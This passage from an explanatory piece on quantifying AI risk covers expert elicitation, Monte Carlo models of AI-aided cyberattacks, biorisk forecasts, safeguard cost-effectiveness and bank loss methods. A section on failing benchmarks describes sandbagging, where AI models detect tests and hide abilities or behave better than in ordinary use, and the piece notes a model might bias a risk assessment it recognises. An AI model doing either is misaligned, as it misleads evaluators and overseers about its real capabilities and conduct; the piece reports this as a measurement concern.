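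The experts then meet to compare their reasons. The discussion should clear up misread questions and bring out evidence that only one person knew about. In this study, superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events, facilitated it. The experts don't have to agree, and afterwards they answer again in private. The analysts combine these second answers.

### From three numbers to a distribution

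An analyst can't multiply ranges as easily as single numbers, so the next step is to turn each answer into a probability distribution, a curve that shows which values are more likely. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as costs they use a related curve called PERT, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is

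mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The curve extends beyond the low and high estimates. If $300,000 and $1.5 million mark the middle 90 percent of possible recovery costs, then 5 percent of the curve must lie below $300,000 and 5 percent above $1.5 million. A computer searches for the ends that meet these conditions. With a most likely value of $650,000, the ends are roughly $150,000 and $2.2 million. The mean is then about $825,000, well above the most likely value, because the curve extends much further above that value than below it.

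Analysts then combine several such curves by Monte Carlo simulation, as they do in FAIR. Suppose the company with the payment agent estimates that criminals will send it between 10 and 130 forged invoices a year, most likely 40, and that each successful fraud will cost between $5,000 and $65,000, most likely $20,000. For simplicity, we treat these limits as the ends of the curves and keep the probability of success at 0.037.

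The computer might first draw 70 attempts and $15,000, which gives an expected loss of $38,850 a year. Next it might draw 35 attempts and $40,000, which gives $51,800. After enough draws, the company can see how often the loss exceeds any given amount.

Multiplying the best guesses gives $29,600 a year. But the mean number of attempts is 50 and the mean cost is $25,000, so the average over the simulation will be close to $46,250. This is over 50% higher only because the simulation takes the long upper ends of the ranges into account.

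When several experts have given estimates, the simulation picks one at random for each draw and uses that person's answers throughout. If one expects about 20 attempts a year and another about 200, averaging them would give 110, a number neither believes. Sampling them separately keeps both views in the result. It also preserves any link between a person's answers, for example if someone who expects more attempts also expects them to succeed more often.

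These curves show uncertainty about the average loss, not how much losses vary from one attack to the next. A few disastrous attacks can account for much of that average, and experts find it hard to allow for them intuitively. Murray and colleagues therefore think their method probably underestimates tail risk, and they recommend modelling it separately.

### Nine experts and one ransomware scenario

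Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the parts of the ransomware scenario, and nine participated. Each was asked for 50 estimates, covering ten parts at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate required four numbers and there were two rounds, so a participant who answered everything had to supply 400 numbers, as well as reasons. The work took weeks or months, which helps to explain why so few accepted and why the researchers used human experts for only one of their nine scenarios.

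The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI in the question became more capable. Some of this is because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of gangs has no obvious upper limit. But the experts' reasons show that they also had different views of how crime works.

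Some experts thought AI would have little effect on the number of gangs because technical skill wasn't the main obstacle to getting into ransomware. For example, LockBit, once the leading ransomware group, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to use old ransomware code and work alone, though they then had to explain why victims would take an unknown gang's threat seriously. AI could also save a gang a lot of time preparing attacks, but a gang that attacked much more often might attract the police.

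Experts disagreed about the probability for ransom negotiation more sharply than about most others. Several doubted that an AI's ability to solve puzzles revealed much about its skill at extortion. One argument was that older models tended to be good at everything or nothing, whereas newer training methods can make a model excellent at programming without improving its writing. If so, a coding benchmark becomes a weaker guide to how well a model can carry out the other parts of an attack.

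The quality of the experts' ranges also varied. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has reason to be less sure and give a wider range, so the researchers checked whether the experts did this. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One participant, apparently without noticing the baseline, gave an estimate with AI that was three times lower than it. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI on one part of the scenario.

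None of this shows who was right. Nine people who all agreed could still have been wrong. A decision-maker can at least see from the wide ranges that the evidence is weak.

### Replacing the experts with AI

Nine scenarios with dozens of parts and several levels of AI ability require thousands of estimates, far more than nine volunteers can provide. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for using language models instead. These models are trained on academic papers, threat reports and technical documents, so they may be able to give useful probabilities at a small fraction of the cost.

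Murray and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic. They gave it five roles, including a network defender, a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. In each role, the model had to work out what the benchmark task involved, propose an estimate, check it for overconfidence and then settle on final numbers.

For the ransomware scenario, the researchers could compare these answers with those of the nine humans. The AI-simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. These gaps multiply when analysts combine the parts, and the human estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated ones.

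The close agreement on probabilities is also less impressive because both groups saw the same baseline and some steps were already likely to succeed. If criminals who reach the encryption stage succeed 80 percent of the time without AI, an estimate of their success rate with AI can be at most a quarter higher.

For the recovery cost, the simulation based on the AI's answers produced these results:

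| | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $0.30 million | $0.65 million | $1.50 million |
| With the best AI in October 2025 | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million |
| With AI that can solve nearly all of the benchmark | $0.38 million | $0.76 million | $1.53 million |

The most likely cost rises by about 17 percent from the first row to the last, but within each row the high estimate is at least four times the low one. The high estimate falls from $1.84 million to $1.53 million when the AI becomes more capable, and nothing in the scenario explains why. The AI-simulated experts made similar mistakes elsewhere, sometimes predicting less uplift from an AI that could do everything a weaker one could and more.

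They also tended to give ranges that were too narrow, which can change the answer by itself. In the payment example, a range from $5,000 to $65,000 around a best guess of $20,000 had a mean of $25,000. If an estimator keeps the best guess but narrows the range to between $15,000 and $25,000, the mean drops by a fifth to $20,000, even though nobody has argued that fraud now costs less. This helps explain why AI appeared to reduce the risk in two of the nine scenarios. The AI-simulated experts also thought that current tools would sometimes hinder a skilled attacker.

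A deeper problem is that AI is estimating the danger from AI. Jackson and colleagues call this circular, because the estimator and the system it assesses are built on the same kind of technology and may share the same blind spots. In the cyberattack study, AI ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, with a human expert checking only some of them, and then estimated how the ability to solve those tasks would affect crime. If it misunderstood what made a task hard, the same mistake could affect both the ranking and the estimates. Jackson and colleagues also worry that a more capable model might recognise that it was taking part in a risk assessment and give biased answers.

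Consistency checks can't show whether the AI-simulated experts' estimates are accurate, because estimates can be consistently wrong. When Murray and colleagues used scores from two benchmarks to describe the same AI systems, the simulated experts' estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. In another comparison, the AI's estimates closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts, which means the two groups' estimates differed from each other.

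AI estimates are still useful for finding which inputs matter most, so that human experts can concentrate on those. But these estimates are a weak basis for declaring a system safe, particularly because the errors found so far mostly understated the risk.

### Estimates for biological attacks

Researchers have asked similar "if an AI could do this" questions about biological weapons. In GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti builds a simple model from historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. He supposes that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. He then estimates how much this would increase the risk of a lone attacker starting an epidemic. Murray and colleagues group this work with a 2025 study by Halstead and Righetti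 of computer worms that use AI.

The effect of the assumption about graduates depends on how many could already make the virus. Ten more percentage points would multiply the number of capable people by eleven if 1 percent already could, but would raise it by only half if 20 percent could. The result also depends on whether the people who gain the skill include anyone who wants to use it. As Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise or access to resources, so the relevant question is how much AI would help someone like that, rather than a typical graduate.

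A larger study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the outcome directly instead of the separate steps. The question, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, was about the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI had several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

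If those rates lasted for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 percent at the first rate and 14 percent at the second. The higher rate adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, since each epidemic in the question kills more than 100,000 people.

The abilities on the list may not account for the whole increase. If AI matches top virologists on a test, it has probably also improved at many other things, and the experts may have allowed for that. Removing that one ability from an AI model might therefore reduce the risk by less than the difference between the two forecasts. The experts also gave a single overall probability, so a reader who disagrees with it can't easily tell which step to dispute.

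### Do the forecasters have a record?

An expert who estimates the annual risk of a rare epidemic at 1.5 percent may never learn in their lifetime whether the right figure was 0.2 percent or 5 percent, whereas people who predict elections or economic growth soon find out how accurate they were.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that good generalist forecasters could compete with specialists on some questions, but disagreed about whether they could on technical ones, such as how much an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that AI systems may match or beat people at some kinds of forecasting. When they wrote in 2026, ForecastBench, which compares the two, had not yet covered the specialised questions that matter most for AI risk. A strong general record is a reason to listen to a forecaster, human or AI, but it doesn't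 show how accurately they estimate AI uplift.

Forecasters could build a more relevant track record by predicting events that happen sooner. Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before uplift studies begin, so that the results can prove them wrong. One of their models already predicts that once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out many more attacks that combine data theft with encryption. Security companies could check this. A correct prediction would support the estimate of how often gangs attack, but not the estimate of what each attack costs.

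### When the tests stop working

An uninformative benchmark score is no use for estimating a risk, even if the link between the two is perfect. On Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the tasks in 2024. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving 55 percent of those it attempted, according to Murray and colleagues. It solved about 99 percent of the easy tasks, 50 percent of the medium ones and 14 percent of the hard ones, so the easy tasks could no longer distinguish it from a better model. BountyBench had more room to measure improvement, with a best score of 12.5 percent, but its public leaderboard did not yet include the newest models.

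Those scores are more than a year old, and AI has improved greatly since then, so analysts can't assume that either benchmark still distinguishes the best models. The researchers' rule is to use a benchmark only while the top models score well below the maximum. Once every new model can solve the hardest task in the experts' questions, the risk model will give the same estimate for all of them, even if the latest is much more dangerous. Switching to a harder benchmark means ranking new tasks and going back to the experts, who need up to a month of part-time work for each scenario.

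AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, which was another concern at the workshop. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability, known as sandbagging, or follow rules that it would break in ordinary use. Either behaviour would make the system look safer than it is. For example, the payment agent might examine every invoice carefully during a test but approve similar ones with little checking in ordinary use.

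More experts or more simulated draws can't correct this, because they all start from the same score. Murray and colleagues warn that hidden ability would lower many estimates at once and could outweigh every other source of error. If hidden ability made each of their four factors 20 percent too low, the estimate of total harm would be 59 percent too low.

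## Using the estimates to choose which risks and safeguards come first

The company whose AI agent pays its suppliers' bills expects to lose $50,000 a year to the agent's ordinary mistakes and, on the averages from its simulation, $46,250 to forged invoices. The total of $96,250 is well over management's limit of $75,000. Management has to decide which problem to tackle first, which safeguards to buy, and whether to pay for better estimates before buying anything.

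Comparing the two totals doesn't settle which risk should come first. The totals are close together and uncertain, and their order depends on how the analysts divided the scenarios. If the analysts split the mistakes into wrong amounts and wrong recipients, forged invoices would probably rank first, even though nothing about the company had changed. The larger risk may also be harder to reduce.

### Where a safeguard removes the most risk

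A forged invoice has a 37 percent chance of reaching the agent, the agent pays 20 percent of the forgeries it receives, and staff miss half of them. Because the analysts multiply these probabilities, halving any one halves the loss from fraud. The best place for a safeguard is therefore the step whose probability the company can reduce by the largest proportion for a given cost. Steps that every route passes through, such as the agent's decision to pay, are good candidates.

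Murray and colleagues recommend using risk models to find bottlenecks. If one AI ability opens up a whole route to harm, or several, a developer can concentrate its safeguards on that ability.

The best step of an attack to test can differ from the best step to defend. Suppose one step succeeds 5 percent of the time and another succeeds 95 percent of the time. Better AI could make success at the hard step up to 20 times as likely but could barely raise the success rate at the easy one, so tests of AI models should concentrate on the hard step. A defender may be able to reduce the risk more at the easy step, where a cheap measure that cut the success rate from 95 to 19 percent would remove four-fifths of the risk. In their study of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues saved effort by not asking for new estimates of any step that already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time. At such a step,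 AI can raise the attacker's overall chance of success by at most 18 percent.

### Risk removed per dollar

Suppose the company is considering three safeguards. Staff could phone any supplier whose invoice gives new bank details, which would cut the share of forgeries they miss from 50 to 30 percent. A forgery detector would cut the share of forgeries that the agent pays from 20 to 4 percent. Checking software would stop half of the agent's ordinary mistakes.

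| Safeguard | Cost per year | Risk removed per year | Risk removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | $700 | $18,500 | $26.43 |
| Forgery detector | $10,000 | $37,000 | $3.70 |
| Checking software | $20,000 | $25,000 | $1.25 |

The phone calls give the best return, even though they remove the least risk. But they would leave the expected loss at $77,750, still over the limit, so the company needs something else as well.

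The table assumes that the company buys only one safeguard. Adding the savings from the phone calls and the detector would give $55,500, which is more than the fraud itself costs. Once staff make the phone calls, fraud costs $27,750 a year. The detector then removes 80 percent of that, or $22,200, and its return falls from $3.70 to $2.22 per dollar. The detector is still worth buying, but the company has to redo the calculation after each purchase.

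Buying safeguards in order of return can also remove less risk than possible when the budget is fixed. If the company has $10,000 and starts with the phone calls, it can no longer afford the detector, which would have removed twice as much risk. With only a few safeguards to choose from, the company can easily compare every affordable combination.

### When a better estimate is worth paying for

The checking software costs $20,000 and halves the loss from mistakes, so it pays for itself only if that loss is more than $40,000 a year. The estimate is $50,000, but the company isn't sure of it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the true figure is $30,000 and a 40 percent chance that it is $80,000. The software would cost the company a net $5,000 in the first case and gain it $20,000 in the second. Over one year, buying it without further research is worth:

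0.6 × (−$5,000) + 0.4 × $20,000 = $5,000

If an audit could reveal the true figure, the company would buy the software only in the second case, for an expected gain of 0.4 × $20,000, or $8,000. That is $3,000 more than the expected gain without the audit. This difference is the value of perfect information, the most the company should pay for any study of the question.

A real audit is worth less because it can be wrong. Suppose it gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whichever figure is true. It would correctly report the high loss 32 percent of the time and wrongly report it 12 percent. If the company buys the software only after such a report, its expected gain is 0.32 × $20,000 − 0.12 × $5,000, or $5,800, which is only $800 more than it would expect without the audit.

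The company knows far less about fraud than about mistakes. In its simulation, fraud could cost between $1,850 and about $313,000 a year. Even at the bottom of that range, the phone calls would save $740 and cost $700. A study of how often criminals attack or how much they steal would therefore have no value for this decision, because no result could change the choice to make the calls.

Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find the largest sources of uncertainty and directing AI evaluations there. That is a sensible place to start, but reducing a large uncertainty is worthwhile only if the result could change what somebody does. Before paying for a new test, a developer could write down which results would lead it to add a safeguard or delay a release. If no plausible result would lead to either, the money is better spent elsewhere.

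### What can go wrong with a colour-coded matrix

Many organisations set priorities without these calculations. They use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and colour each cell green, yellow or red. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can put risks in the wrong order.

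Cox required only that every risk in a red cell be larger than every risk in a green one, with size measured as frequency times severity. This means a red cell can't share an edge with a green cell. Expected loss rises along the shared edge, so a risk just inside the red cell at the low end is smaller than one just inside the green cell at the high end. If the scales start at zero, a red cell can't be in the lowest row or column either, because it would include risks with almost no expected loss. A matrix that colours the corner for very rare catastrophes red therefore breaks the requirement.

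Even a matrix that meets this requirement can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a four-cell grid covers frequencies up to 100 a year and losses up to $100,000 per event, with both scales divided in the middle. The low-low cell is green, the high-high cell is red, and the other two are yellow. A risk that occurs 60 times a year and costs $15,000 each time has an expected annual loss of $900,000, and its high frequency puts it in a yellow cell. Another that occurs 40 times a year and costs $35,000 each time has an expected annual loss of $1.4 million, but it falls in the green cell.

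This can happen systematically when more frequent events tend to be less severe. In both examples, the frequency and the loss in thousands of dollars add up to 75. Among all risks with that total, every yellow one has a lower expected loss than every green one. A manager who dealt with the yellow risks first would do worse than one who chose at random. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

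In a risk matrix, bands that each cover a factor of ten work better for risks of very different sizes, but expected losses within a single cell can then differ by up to a factor of a hundred. The ranges of expected loss in neighbouring cells also still overlap.

Simple ratings can be useful as a first sort. A committee can rate a long list of risks in an afternoon, and if it only wants to set aside the obviously minor ones, confusing two risks of similar size does little damage. Where the evidence is so poor that an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, a dollar figure may be no more informative than a rating band. Cox himself recommended using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. But colour ratings are a poor basis for dividing up a budget. Committees can partly address this by recording the frequency and severity they had in mind for each rating.

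### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues used their models to compare AI's effect on nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated the yearly economic damage from each without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with AI that could reliably solve the tasks in their two benchmarks. They divided the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods that lists 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to the final damage. They assumed that attackers could use the AI without restrictions and that defenders would not improve their defences in response.

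The levels in the table come from RAND's scale of attackers, on which 5 is the most capable.

| Attack | Attacker's level | Estimated risk with the best AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and business email fraud | 1 | Higher (largest rise) |
| Data theft using purchased passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | 2 | Higher |
| Denial of service (overloading a system with traffic) | 3 | Higher |
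| Ransomware against small businesses | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large businesses | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

The estimated risk from phishing rose most because AI could already write personalised emails and research their recipients. The estimates for attacks on large infrastructure sites were based on the view that current AI couldn't help much with sophisticated break-ins, but that a system able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could. The total risk estimates were significantly higher still at that level of ability. The increase in risk had no clear relationship to the attacker's skill, so the results don't support a general rule that AI helps either amateurs or experts most.

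The two falls are doubtful, because access to AI should seldom make an attacker much worse off. A capable spy who finds a tool unhelpful can stop using it. The falls came partly from the AI-simulated experts' overly narrow ranges and partly from their view that AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell, and because the factors are multiplied together, a 5 percent reduction in each would lower the total by nearly 19 percent.

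Murray and colleagues also looked separately at the number of attacks and the chance that each succeeds. With the best AI of October 2025, the chance of success rose in every scenario except data theft and espionage, but data theft had one of the two largest increases in the number of attacks. A company worried about data theft might therefore prepare for more attempts before preparing for more sophisticated ones.

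Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger victims. For ransomware, the estimated number of gangs attacking small businesses rose, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For infrastructure, more capable AI drew relatively more attackers to large sites, but successful attacks increased less there than at small sites.

Most of the inputs came from the simulated experts, and the human experts estimated much larger increases in the one scenario that both groups assessed. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions but think the results can help set priorities.

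### Dividing an increase among its causes

When several factors change at once, analysts need a fair way to say how much each contributed. In one case, AI tools triple the payment agent's loss from fraud, from $29,600 to $88,800, by raising the number of criminals from eight to twelve and the attempts by each from five to ten. The increase in criminals adds $14,800 if it happens first but $29,600 if it happens second, because by then each criminal makes twice as many attempts.

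The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages a factor's contribution over every possible order. Here the extra criminals account for $22,200 of the increase and the extra attempts for $37,000. Murray and colleagues applied the method to the logarithm of the risk, which turns multiplication into addition and makes the order irrelevant. Each factor's share is then

shareᵢ = 100 × log(mᵢ) / (|log m₁| + |log m₂| + |log m₃| + |log m₄|)

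where mᵢ is the factor's average with AI divided by its average without AI. In the example, the number of criminals has m = 1.5 and the attempts have m = 2, so their shares are about 37 and 63 percent. The other two factors do not change and get zero. A factor that falls gets a negative share.

No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and the same factor could account for most of the change in one and little or none in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The reasons given included the greater risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks. Five tactics had the most influence on an attack's chance of success: getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, moving through the network and causing the final damage. Even their effects were inconsistent, and in some scenarios AI seemed to make it harder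 to get in, which may be another effect of the narrow ranges.

Shapley shares show what proportion of a change each factor accounts for, but not how large the change is. The shares are the same whether every factor rises by 1 percent or every factor doubles. They also don't show where to put a safeguard. Phoning the supplier may still be the cheapest remedy even if an influx of new criminals explains most of an increase.

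Murray and colleagues also measured how much the range of possible totals would change if one factor were known exactly. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so in this analysis no single measurement would resolve most of it.

### Measuring the attacker's costs

Another way to find where AI matters most is to measure how much effort it saves the attacker. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) takes this approach. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the researchers used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose representative attacks, which they divided into stages. Experts then identified the bottlenecks, the stages that take at least 10 percent of the attacker's total resources. The researchers then measured how much AI reduces the resources those stages require.

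For the payment agent, suppose a criminal needs ten hours for each fraud and spends six of them making the forgery look right. If AI cuts those six hours to one, each fraud takes five hours and the criminal can make twice as many attempts. The forgeries may be no more convincing than before, so comparing success rates alone would not reveal the increase. Murray and colleagues would have to include it in their estimate of attempts per attacker.

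Cost can miss a bottleneck, because a stage can be cheap to try and still fail nearly every time. Such a stage would fall below the 10 percent cutoff even though most attacks fail there. Converting lower costs into harm also requires an estimate of how many more attacks criminals would launch. Murray and colleagues chose to focus on likelihood partly because they thought it would apply to more kinds of risk.

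### What a six-week delay achieves

Analysts can also rank policies by how long they postpone a danger. In November 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

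The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over AI research. The group uses its model to project how much later certain milestones would arrive under a given policy. The result is a wide distribution, and the median is its midpoint. The effect is much smaller than six weeks because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

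The project has applied similar modelling to other policies. One is a waiting period, during which a company can't use a new model to improve later ones. Another is a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates the effect of a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027.

| Policy | Estimated delay | What it delays |
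|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 15 percent cap on computing power | 1 year | The "intelligence explosion" (runaway acceleration of AI progress) |

The rows use different milestones, so they are not exactly comparable. But the longest delay is more than a hundred times the shortest, and the choice of milestone is unlikely to reverse their order. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These estimates support the order of the two waiting periods, but they aren't independent evidence, because any error in the model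 would affect both sets of results.

Days of delay are also only one measure of a policy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the pause was mainly meant to improve the security of the company's models and their alignment, meaning how reliably they act as intended. If the pause prevented the theft of a model, it could be worth far more than the three days of delay. The estimate is a good reason not to count the pause as a substantial slowdown, but it does not measure how much risk the pause removed.

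### When a ranking is more reliable than its numbers

Poor estimates can still produce a good ranking if they are wrong in the same way. If the company has overestimated the number of forged invoices threefold, it has overstated the benefits of the phone calls and the detector equally, so their order does not change.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. Gan tested a policy that took extra computing power for safety from customers, mostly early on. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 75 percent, the policy cut it to 51 percent, and if the chance was 25 percent, the policy cut it to 14 percent. Both results were within one percentage point of the best tested policy that also took computing power from capability research. People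 with very different estimates of the danger could therefore agree that the simpler policy does nearly as well, if they accept the rest of the model.

Errors that differ from one estimate to the next do not cancel. Suppose two estimates have independent errors that are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, and each estimate has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of five of the truth. If one risk looks twice as large as the other, the chance that it is actually larger is about 69 percent. If it looks ten times as large, the chance is about 95 percent. A ranking based on rough estimates can therefore separate very large risks from very small ones, but it is less reliable for ordering the risks in between.

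The nine cyberattack models probably have errors of both kinds. The AI-simulated experts' estimates fell furthest below the human experts' on quantities, such as the number of attackers. If the same was true in the other eight scenarios, the models would understate the increase in risk most where AI attracts more criminals or raises the damage, and least where it mainly improves the chance of success. That could change which scenario ranks first, but nobody can check this because only one scenario has human estimates.

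Most current models ignore dependence between the steps of a scenario, which can also change the ranking. Multiplying the steps' probabilities as though they were independent may distort the estimate only slightly for a two-step scenario but badly for a ten-step one. Jackson and colleagues warn that estimates from models with different structures are hard to compare, even when the models describe the same scenario.

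Some decisions need accurate absolute figures as well as a good ranking. If the company's estimates of loss were all double the true figures, the three safeguards would still rank in the same order of return. But the checking software would remove only $12,500 of risk for $20,000, so it wouldn't be worth buying. For the same reason, a ranking can't show whether the total risk is within management's limit.

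Attackers can also make a correct ranking wrong by responding to it. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group once known for both stealing and encrypting its victims' data, which now increasingly just steals it. Good backups let a victim recover encrypted files, but they don't stop a criminal from publishing stolen ones. A company that had ranked backups first would need to redo its ranking.

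## Financial measures of loss applied to AI

The company with the payment agent has so far ranked its risks by expected loss. A bank would also want to know how much it could lose in a very bad year, because such a year could bankrupt it. Banks have standard ways to sort and measure such losses, and researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI.

### Seven kinds of loss

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for bank regulators. Its Basel II rules sort operational losses into seven types. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) uses these types to study AI at American banks. The table pairs each type with an invented AI example.

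| Type of loss | What it covers | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Fraud by staff | An employee tampers with an agent's data so that it pays his own invoices |
| External fraud | Fraud, theft and cyberattacks by outsiders | A caller imitates the finance director's voice and orders a transfer |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Discrimination, unsafe working conditions | A hiring system marks down women |
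| Clients, products and business practices | Misselling, broken rules, breaches of duty to customers | A chatbot invents the terms of a loan |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, vandalism | An AI controller lets a server room overheat |
| Business disruption and system failures | Outages and breakdowns | An update to the AI model stops all payments for a day |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Processing errors, failed transactions | The agent pays the wrong account |

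These categories mostly describe what went wrong for the bank, and one AI failure can fall into several of them. A fabricated output belongs in the last row if it puts a false account number on a payment, but under clients and products if it misleads a customer. Deepfakes, which are realistic imitations of a person's face or voice, mostly lead to external fraud. Data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a system learns from or consults, could be internal or external fraud, depending on who did it, or business disruption if the system stops working.

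McLemore and Mihov expected AI to affect only four of the types and thought internal fraud, employment practices and physical damage were less exposed. They may have underestimated the exposure of employment practices, now that companies use AI to rank job applicants.

ISACA tries to record the causes as well, with its list of 13 triggers. Its conference post names five of them: hallucinations, anthropomorphism, model drift, explainability gaps (nobody can work out why a system gave a certain result) and robustness failures (a system breaks down on unusual or hostile inputs). The post also describes data poisoning and deepfakes as precursors of familiar losses, but doesn't say whether they are among the 13. Reputational damage, one of the familiar losses it mentions, isn't among the seven types because Basel II excluded it from operational risk.

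Drift is the hardest of the five to fit into a loss record. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores loan applications while its bank moves into a new group of customers. The model scores every application on time and passes every availability check, but its decisions get steadily worse. The bank has no outage to report and no obvious date for the loss. The cost may eventually appear as unpaid loans, which a bank would normally record as credit losses.

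*Tall order* reports that banks already disagree about how to classify operational losses. The Basel list is also becoming outdated. According to *Basel's archaic op risk taxonomy gets a makeover*, it dates from 2001 and includes cheque-kiting, a fraud that exploits the delay before a cheque clears. WatersTechnology's *AI won't stay in its risk category* notes that JP Morgan now lists AI as a separate risk factor in its annual filing to investors. A bank can do this and still classify AI losses under the old categories, as ISACA favours, although the two approaches seem to conflict. The Actuaries Institute's *AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* suggests treating AI in daily operations as an amplifier of other risks, while reporting it as a material risk.

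The most useful change for measurement would be to label each loss with its cause. In August 2025 the European Banking Authority published a new classification with extra flags. Experts quoted in *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* think banks could use these flags to track AI. A bank could then file a deepfake theft under external fraud, where it belongs, and still include it in its total for losses that involved AI.

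### From single losses to a year's total

Once a bank has a record of losses, it can estimate how much the yearly total will vary. The standard method, the loss distribution approach, uses one probability distribution for the number of losses in a year and another for the cost of each. The year's total is

L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

where N is the number of losses and each X is the cost of one. A Monte Carlo simulation draws N, usually from a Poisson distribution, and then a cost for each loss, which gives a spread of possible years. The company's earlier simulation of fraud showed how unsure it was about the average, whereas this one shows how far an actual year could be from the average.

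The spread of the yearly loss depends heavily on how much the cost varies from one mistake to the next. If the payment agent makes an average of 10 uncaught mistakes a year and each costs exactly $5,000, the standard deviation of the yearly total is about $16,000. Suppose instead that half of the mistakes cost less than $1,000, but a few cost so much that the average is still $5,000. If these costs follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed costs, about one mistake in 70 would cost more than $50,000. The expected loss is $50,000 a year in both cases, but the standard deviation in the second is about $79,000.

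*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) argues that this approach suits AI agents better than the methods banks use for loans. Banks have long records of how often borrowers with a given credit rating default, but serious failures by AI agents are rare and have no stable rate.

### Why the Basel Committee withdrew banks' own models

Under Basel II, a bank with its regulator's permission could use its own model to decide how much capital to hold against operational losses. Capital is money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before they reach depositors and other creditors. The bank had to hold enough to cover a year's operational losses in 999 years out of 1,000.

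In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed removing these models from its capital rules, and its final reforms, published in December 2017, replaced them with a standard formula. The Committee objected that the models were too complex and that banks built them too differently for their results to be comparable.

Two reasonable analysts could disagree about the payment agent's losses even if both accept that half of its mistakes cost less than $1,000 and that the average is $5,000. If one fits a lognormal curve and the other a Pareto curve, which has a longer tail, their estimates of the loss in the worst year in 1,000 are roughly $0.8 million and $1.9 million respectively. The answer depends on the cost of the worst mistake in 10,000, which the company would see about once in a thousand years at 10 mistakes a year. A bank that wanted to hold less capital had a reason to prefer the lognormal curve.

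The replacement formula depends mainly on a bank's income, with an adjustment for its average losses over the previous ten years. This makes banks easier to compare but barely accounts for new risks. Two banks with the same income and the same past losses would need the same capital, even if only one of them had just started letting AI agents make payments without approval.

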